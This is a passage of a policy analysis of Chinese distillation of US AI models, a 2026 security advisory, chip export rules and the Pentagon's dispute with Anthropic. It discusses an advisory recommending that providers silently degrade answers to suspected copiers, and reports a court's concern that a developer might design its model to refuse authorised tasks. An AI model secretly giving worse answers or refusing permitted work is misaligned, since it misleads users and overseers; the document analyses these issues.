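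Bloomberg reported that the companies were working together, while Just Security complained that they were not collaborating to stop model copying. The accounts differ because Bloomberg was describing limited exchanges of information, and Just Security wanted a joint response.

Several companies with relevant evidence are outside the Forum. SpaceXAI is not a member, although US agencies say Chinese developers have also copied from its Grok models. No startups or smaller developers are members either. A startup's model may be a less attractive target, but its staff are also less likely to have time for a legal review before they call a competitor about a suspicious customer.

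Companies outside the Forum can still get some information. Anthropic said it also shared its technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities, and it did not mention limiting them to Forum members. Companies can also learn from what the government publishes, and it published a lot in September.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese copying of American models. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web give these details of the allegations:

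| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Legal work, written reasoning and the ability to carry out tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Software engineering, mathematics and training data for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Better customer service and task handling in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data, including for its M2 model |
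| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Reasoning, coding and task handling for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also repeated the White House's July claim that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

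Some details in the advisory warrant caution. It links DeepSeek's campaign to R1 and V3, but most of the American models it lists for DeepSeek, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original versions of both, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Liu Chang, the Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

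The agencies recommended that providers compare each account's usage with what is normal for its subscription, flag new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and look for groups of accounts with matching timing and behaviour. They also recommended that providers limit how fast accounts can send requests, tighten access, obscure parts of the model's output that are useful for training, and test their own defences by attacking them.

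A provider can do all of that by itself. The agencies also called for intelligence sharing among model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because no single provider can see all of a campaign spread across many services. This went further than the White House's April offer to help companies coordinate, because three security agencies were now publicly recommending a form of joint action. The advisory did not legally require anyone to take part. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would need.

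The agencies' most unusual advice was that providers alter the answers they give to users they suspect of copying their models. A provider can reduce the depth of the reasoning it returns, reach a correct answer by a different route, or vary the style. It should not tell the user, because a developer that knew it was getting inferior answers would switch accounts. If the developer doesn't know, it might train on those answers and end up with a worse model. The agencies wanted providers to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and to inform them of any change.

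### When the alarm is wrong

Silent alteration is a clever defence against real copiers, but it can unexpectedly harm users who are mistaken for them. A business that sends many similar requests, or a laboratory that runs a model through thousands of test questions, can look much like a copying campaign.

Even a good detector can flag more honest customers than dishonest ones, because honest customers are far more common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider has one million accounts and that 10,000 of them belong to copying campaigns. If its detector catches 90 percent of the copying accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones, it will flag 9,000 copying accounts and 9,900 honest ones. More than half of the accounts receiving altered answers would then be honest.

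According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), the agencies reserved altered answers for malicious requests that a provider has identified with high confidence. That restriction would prevent many mistakes. If a stricter detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of honest accounts and caught 60 percent of the copying ones, the provider would alter answers for 6,000 copying accounts and 990 honest ones. About one in seven of the accounts given altered answers would still be honest, and 4,000 copying accounts would still get full-quality answers.

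How much a mistake harms a customer depends on the alteration. A slightly different style does little harm if the answer is still correct. Shallower reasoning is more harmful if the customer is checking a contract or looking for a fault in a program, since the answer may be wrong but look fine.

Degrading answers secretly also makes mistakes harder to find. A customer whose account is wrongly closed will complain, and the provider can then correct the error and improve its detector, but a customer who is wrongly given worse answers may decide the model isn't very good and leave, and the provider may never find out why. Because the agencies published the advice, even customers who haven't been flagged now have some reason to wonder whether their answers are being degraded. The exception for evaluators is sensible, but it works only if the provider knows who they are. An independent tester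 who signs up anonymously, perhaps to see what ordinary customers get, could publish scores for a deliberately weakened model.

Joint action would make these mistakes worse. When a single provider misjudges a customer, the customer can go to a competitor. If providers share a list of suspects and all act on it, the competitor will repeat the first provider's error, and nobody will have told the customer that there is an error to correct. Companies could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence behind a suspicion and letting each provider judge it, though busy security teams might well accept the other company's conclusion.

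### Holding back the newest models together

Detection begins only after a rival has gained access. A stronger proposal is a coordinated limited release, which would delay that access. The leading American developers would offer their most advanced models only to trusted partners at first and to everyone else later. Just Security reports that Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, is preparing an analysis of whether limited releases could rebuild part of the American lead.

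Individual companies have already restricted the release of their models. Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected partners, who used it to improve their defences. Just Security notes that a wider release would have exposed the model's abilities to copying as well as direct misuse. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither restriction depended on a competitor doing the same.

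How well a restriction on copying works depends on what competitors do. Suppose three companies finish comparable models in the same month. Two limit theirs to trusted partners for 90 days, and the third sells its model to anyone from the first day. The rival copies the third company's model and loses no time, while the two cautious companies give up 90 days of public sales. If the third company waits 30 days, the rival is delayed by only 30 days, however long the other two wait, because it can copy whichever comparable model is released first. If the third company's model is clearly worse, the other two still gain something by waiting, because the rival can copy only the weaker model until they release theirs.

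The benefit could be considerable if everyone took part. Meserole has put the American lead at four to six months, so making a rival wait three months for access would cause a delay of at least half that lead. This is an upper estimate of the gain, because Chinese developers would keep improving their models by other means while they waited.

Trusted access is also hard to keep narrow. Admitting only a few partners excludes many hospitals, software firms and security teams that could use the model for good purposes, but each added partner is another possible source of leaks. The companies would also have to agree on which models are advanced enough to hold back and when the waiting period ends. Such an agreement carries more antitrust risk than exchanging suspicious network addresses, because it looks much more like competitors restricting what they sell.

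The government could make an agreement between companies unnecessary by asking each one separately for the same thing, as it did with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Officials would still have to persuade every developer with a comparable model, since a rival could copy the model of any developer that refused.

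## Why do AI companies' interests diverge?

A company may decline to join an effort against a rival because it expects its competitors to do the work anyway, or because it makes money from the rival. A government has to respond differently to these two refusals, even though they can sound the same.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, five companies can each spend 3 to tighten their defences against a rival, and each company that does so brings a benefit of 1 to all five, itself included. If all five spend, each receives 5 and ends up 2 ahead. But a company that spends nothing while the other four spend receives 4. Whatever the others do, a company gets back only 1 of the 3 it spends, so if each decides alone, none will spend and all five miss the gain of 2.

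All five companies prefer 2 to 0, so each has reason to accept an arrangement in which everyone contributes and someone checks. A government could set this up by bringing the companies together and verifying that each does its share, or it could impose the same duty on all of them.

A sixth company in this example earns 6 from the rival and would lose that income by joining. Like the others, it would pay 3, and its payment would bring 1 to each of the six.

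| Gain to each company | Nobody pays | The other five pay | All six pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the original five | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| The company that earns 6 from the rival | 6 | 11 | 3 |

The original five companies should agree to pay if they are assured that everybody will, because they would move from 0 to 3. The same assurance would deter the sixth company, which would drop from 6 to 3. Telling it that the others have already agreed makes it even less willing to join, because it would then get 11 by staying out and only 3 by joining. Somebody would have to offer it more than 8 to change its decision. The other five wouldn't offer that much, since its payment is worth only 5 to them together. A government might, if it had its own reasons for holding the rival back, or it could threaten the company with a loss larger than 8.

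In this example, the effort is only a little weaker without the sixth company. But a joint refusal to sell could collapse without it. In that case, the company with the most reason to stay out may be the one whose help matters most.

### Developers of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come closest to the original five. They charge for access to models that nobody else can run, and each loses sales when a cheaper model does the same work. They would gain from pressure on Chinese developers even if copying posed no danger to national security. Their complaints may still be true, but officials who rely on these companies for evidence should consider their commercial interest.

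Anthropic has gone furthest. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company urged tighter export controls in July. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He said the lead could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation. By his estimate, distillation had halved the American lead. This is a large claim, and Anthropic wants the government to act on it.

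Chhabra also said that Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" for facilitating distillation. In February the company had counted about 24,000 accounts across three campaigns. Either the trade had grown enormously in five months or he was counting something much broader, perhaps every account resellers had opened.

Anthropic's two main policies on China have very different costs. By refusing to sell Claude to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, Anthropic gives up paying customers whom competitors are free to accept, and it does so without knowing whether any other company will give up that revenue too. Tighter chip controls would cost Anthropic much less, and Nvidia would bear most of the cost. The controls would slow Chinese developers, including any that never copied Claude, and leave fewer buyers competing for the same chips.

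The other closed developers have been less outspoken about copying. Google, for example, has proportionally less to lose from a cheap copy of Gemini than Anthropic does from a cheap copy of Claude, because Google earns most of its money from advertising.

SpaceXAI may be in the most awkward position. If DeepSeek copied from Grok, as American agencies allege, SpaceXAI has the same grievance as Anthropic. But its parent company, SpaceX, has bought Anysphere, as AsiaOne notes, and Anysphere has a product built on Moonshot's Kimi. A joint refusal to use Chinese models would therefore help one SpaceX business but deprive another of a model it had found useful.

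### Nvidia

Nvidia makes money when a company trains or runs a model, whoever developed it. If an American business switches from Claude to Qwen, Anthropic loses a customer, but Nvidia may lose nothing because someone still has to buy chips to run Qwen.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, according to Fedasiuk. He was more careful before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) called open models important to America's freedom to innovate, but did not say whose models he meant. He also said that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology.

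According to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang continues to argue that letting American companies compete in China, within national security limits, could preserve American leadership. He argues that a complete ban could speed up the development of competing Chinese processors. This argument suits Nvidia's commercial interests, but it may still be right.

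Sales to the region were still substantial in late 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, although it had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out computing power and often sells access to models from many developers, so it can collect a fee whichever model the customer chooses. Some American providers already earn money running the Chinese models that Airbnb uses.

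Cloud providers have less reason to resist sharing evidence of fraud. A provider that closes a reseller's accounts loses the income from them, but it also protects the developers whose models it sells.

The largest providers have interests on both sides. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so all three share in the losses when a cheap copy takes business from a closed model. Google also sells its own closed models. If it stopped hosting Chinese models at an official's request, its cloud business would give up revenue partly for the benefit of Gemini, and managers in the two businesses might well respond to the request differently.

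### Companies that use Chinese models

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere need models that work at a reasonable price, not a victory for Chinese developers. According to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, DoorDash's leaders plan to keep the most sensitive tasks with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, which are far cheaper.

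Open-weight models appeal to companies partly because of their price. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies also value the freedom to fine-tune these models, which means training them further for a particular job. To sort customer complaints, for example, a company may get better value from a small model its own engineers have fine-tuned than from the most capable model on the market.

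In August, five Democratic senators instead blamed the administration's unpredictable treatment of American models, citing the June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline and the request to limit GPT-5.6. They argued that customers who fear losing an American model without warning will adopt foreign ones. Bresnick agreed that the unpredictability makes matters worse but thought cost was the bigger reason. He is probably right, since DoorDash's routine work would be cheaper on a Chinese model even if the administration were predictable.

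Chinese models carry a supply risk. Bresnick mentioned "scuttlebutt" that Beijing might stop foreigners from using its most advanced models. An American company could keep running the version it had already downloaded, but it would get no improvements. Officials might persuade more companies to switch by pointing to this risk than by appealing to patriotism or requiring disclosure of the models they use, which the administration has considered. A good, cheap American alternative would be more persuasive than any of these.

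### Startups, investors and American open-weight developers

Startups have most of the same reasons to use Chinese models and less money to replace them. Fedasiuk cites a group for smaller technology companies that urged Trump not to ban Chinese open models. He also describes a 20 July *Washington Post* article in which the investor Bill Gurley argued that the free-market principles behind American innovation conflict with treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained. Investors in startups also have a financial interest, because cheap models lower the costs of the companies they own.

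According to Fedasiuk, people in this camp maintain that nothing improper has happened to American intellectual property. Their position doesn't depend on that claim, because a startup founder can accept that Moonshot copied Claude and still object to losing a tool she obtained lawfully and has no replacement for.

Several American companies also release open-weight models, including Meta with Muse Glimmer, Nvidia with Nemotron and Reflection AI with Beam. A licence requirement for every open-weight model would burden all three, but a ban on Chinese ones would remove some of their strongest competitors. Meta could therefore oppose the licence requirement and welcome the ban, while a startup that just wants the cheapest model would lose from either.

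### Selling the H200

These conflicts are best documented in chip exports, because the government has to approve the sales and Congress can demand the records. After Trump agreed to H200 sales in return for a 25 percent fee, a January 2026 Commerce Department rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

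The conditions dealt with several American worries at once. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里字节曾向美方提供英伟达晶片销华条件修改意见*, a report in the Singapore newspaper, lists them:

- Testing before export had to confirm that the chips' performance met the rules.
- Chinese customers could buy no more than half the quantity that American customers bought.
- Nvidia had to show that there was enough supply in the United States.
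- Chinese customers needed adequate security and could not put the chips to military use.

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) showed that chipmakers had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, about a quarter. Alibaba had approval for 75,000. Four months after the period these records cover, American security agencies accused Alibaba of copying Claude and GPT-5.

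Nvidia's smaller competitor AMD also had approval to ship similar quantities of AI chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). If Nvidia had chosen not to sell to those buyers, AMD could have tried to win their business. A chipmaker that would willingly refuse such sales if its competitors did too therefore has good reason not to refuse alone.

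Outlook India reports that China had received none of the approved H200s by May, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s to China. The approvals are good evidence of what the companies wanted and what the government would allow, but weak evidence of how much computing power China gained.

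Chinese buyers also had at least a chance to comment on the conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers on 2 December that Commerce had shared its draft conditions with the company early in the year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu for their views, and Teter relayed their edits to American agencies on a call that Kessler had asked him to join. This account comes from a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It was unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits. Lianhe Zaobao reports that a Commerce spokesperson said the department routinely discusses proposed conditions with applicants and that the final ones were strict.

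Suppliers often tell regulators about their customers' objections. But in this case, Nvidia's customers included companies that parts of the same government wanted to hold back, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in getting its customers terms they could accept.

### The November rule on data centres

The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.

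The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Commerce had cleared Alibaba to buy about 100 times that many H200s outright. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two such sites.

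The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator in Malaysia needs permission if it begins using its existing chips to serve a Chinese developer above the threshold. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

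The rule affects cloud companies unevenly. It adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters as long as the supplier reports the transaction. An American provider building a data centre in Malaysia may therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. But the American provider still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese developer, so it may lose some of its customers.

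The government can still approve sales after reviewing applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and chipmakers and data-centre operators will presumably ask for a higher threshold or wider exemptions.

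### Three bills and the lobbying over them

In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to keep the proposed GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The proposal would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. At the December 2026 hearing, the proposal's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it and had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said that he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the proposal's details. But in his written statement that day, he endorsed its central idea, that America should always get the most advanced chips first.

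Three other measures had much better prospects in December 2026. Eastland describes what they would do:

| Bill | Main effect | Industry's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limits Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips | Nvidia lobbied against Banks's earlier bill |
| Chip Security Act | Directs Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | An industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible |
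| MATCH Act | Further restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after talks with allies | Equipment makers won a softer rule on servicing machines already in China |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed considerably since its introduction. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the original version gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. On 1 December Lau and colleagues described the updated bill as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips, but a few days later Eastland reported that the ban would last at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, so a ban that starts at Blackwell's level would not by itself end H200 sales.

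The equipment makers won a modest but useful concession in the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from sending staff to maintain certain equipment in China. They will now need American permission instead. ASML had a lot at stake because it expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue.

Opponents say the bills would repeat an old mistake. In Townhall on 17 November, former congressman Todd Tiahrt recalled voting in 1998 to put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to loosen the law. Tiahrt thinks chip controls will likewise drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The satellite case is a good reason to be wary of writing detailed controls into statute, where officials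 can't easily correct them. It is a weaker guide to what will happen in China, which may build its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there.

By December Nvidia's resistance to tracking had weakened. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. By then, the scandal over his links with an executive at Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore data-centre company, had made it much harder for Nvidia to refuse. A government that wants to change the position of a company whose income is at stake may have to wait for a similar opportunity.

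On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. That morning he had told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three bills. The bills were not yet law in early December, but Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

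### A divided government

The administration also has conflicting interests, many of them visible on 19 November 2026. That day, the data-centre rule took effect, Representative Mast published the licence records, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report the same day that Kessler had pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The original report, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, relied on three people with knowledge of the matter.

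Kessler oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce bureau that issued the data-centre rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually announce that someone else wrote their rules. The wording suggests that the officials who wanted tighter controls did not leave the drafting to the officials who had been approving exports, though the release doesn't explain the arrangement.

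Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China while allowing sales of the older H200. These positions need not conflict, since a government can reasonably restrict its best technology and sell the rest. But he also wanted good relations with Xi during trade talks, and he pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back while both parties in Congress were attacking the company.

The 25 percent fee means that the government, like the sixth company in the invented example, would earn money from the rival. If officials asked Nvidia to give up its Chinese customers voluntarily, Huang could point out that the same administration had set the terms for serving them and asked for a share of the price.

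## How far can a government press a company that does not want to take part?

A company with good commercial reasons to stay out may refuse. The US government has at least six ways to press it, and by November 2026 officials had used or threatened to use all six on American AI developers. As far as the public record shows, they had not used any of these to make a developer act against a Chinese rival. The disputes were about safeguards, military contracts and access to new models, but they give other developers a fair idea of what could happen if they refuse.

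The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | Legal basis | What it allows | Use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and public criticism | None needed | Officials may ask, praise and blame | Regular |
| Contracts | Federal procurement law | An agency chooses its suppliers and proposes terms | The Pentagon demanded new terms from Anthropic |
| Control over access to new models | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary | The government tests models before release | OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
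| Export controls on a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners get a technology | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The government can put its own orders first and demand information | Reporting duties from 2023, and a threat to Anthropic in 2026 |
| Supply-chain designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | An agency can exclude a supplier and keep its products out of contractors' work for the agency | Anthropic, March 2026 |

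### Meetings, criticism and contracts

Officials do not need a statute to invite executives to the White House, as they did when negotiating the Accord, or to criticise them in public. Such criticism can still hurt a company. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The shares had closed at $97.17 the day before and were trading at about $87 that morning. The shares were already well below their opening price, so nobody can say how much of the fall Michael caused.

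Contracts give the government more direct leverage, because it has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that disliked the clause could give up the contract. Anthropic, which investors valued at almost $2 trillion in November, could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years. The threat of losing a contract would be much more frightening to a startup whose main customer is the military.

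### Who may use a new model

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the testing as voluntary and run by the National Security Agency. Gioino reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the testing framework in July and sent back edits. The administration announced the finished version in August without publishing it.

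On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while the Commerce Department's order was still keeping Anthropic's two newest models offline. OpenAI may have been happy to comply, since it already ran a restricted programme for its cybersecurity model. But it decided while the government was showing what it could do to a competitor, so it is hard to judge from the request alone how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

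The White House reportedly planned to use a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to control who gets new models. The administration had presented Gold Eagle as a way to find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to a source in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. A White House official denied that it approves releases, and may be right about the law, since the executive order only asks for early access. But if developers expect trouble for ignoring the government's list, the White House can control access without a legal veto.

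### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a restriction on foreigners can affect American customers that employ them. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule.

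The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Commerce lifted it after what CNBC called weeks of intense negotiations. For a company that sells access by subscription and by use, a worldwide shutdown was potentially much more serious than losing one government contract.

The five Democratic senators who complained of unpredictability in August, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, also asked the administration what legal authority it had for such orders. They asked what standards it uses to judge a model a national security risk, which agencies decide, and how a company can challenge the decision. Without those answers, a developer can't easily tell whether it is meeting a security standard or keeping officials happy, and an official could exploit that uncertainty without making a threat.

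The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but it would lose one of the most useful arguments companies have against agencies.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities and require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It also lets the government collect information from industry. The Biden administration used that authority from 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, until Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

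On 24 February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He never did, so no court has decided whether he could. The regulations normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, though Commerce can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and the Pentagon could have answered that a supplier's terms can't exempt it from a defence statute.

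The Act is better suited to making a company supply the government than to making it stop supplying someone else. Officials could perhaps direct scarce chips to defence projects, leaving few for other buyers, but refusing service to a Chinese developer doesn't fill a defence order. The Act also provides for voluntary agreements among competitors, which a company can decline to join.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

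American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Government customers had praised Claude's performance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

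Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions on the military's use of Claude. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not safely do either. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the deployed software or see how the military used Claude.

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and raised the Defense Production Act as an alternative. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential. They make more sense as bargaining, because they gave Anthropic two reasons to give in.

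Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

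The formal documents that followed were narrower than his announcement. On 3 March Hegseth signed designations that excluded Anthropic's products from specified defence procurements. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove those products within 180 days and to apply the prohibition to defence contracts. A missile manufacturer that used Claude only to write advertisements for its civilian products would have had to stop under Hegseth's announcement, but could continue under the formal designations.

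Companies reacted quickly to the wider threat. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated in a lawsuit that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, when Michael emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close". That email makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

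### How rivals and their employees reacted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. Amodei, whose company had just lost business to OpenAI, called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater" in an internal memo, which later leaked.

According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts barred mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Those limits look very similar to the two that Anthropic had refused to drop. The full wording of the contracts may differ in ways that matter to the military, but the similarity makes it harder to believe that such limits alone make a supplier a security risk.

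Some employees of rival developers supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a March brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Technology trade associations also supported Anthropic and said their members feared similar treatment.

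In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on vital technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A commander does need to know whether a system will work in an emergency, but that is a good reason to buy a different model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

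### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, under section 4713. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

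On 27 August, Lin issued her final ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting against it. She also ruled that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

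The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation two to one on 25 September. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas section 3252 refers to "an adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought only its conduct mattered. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

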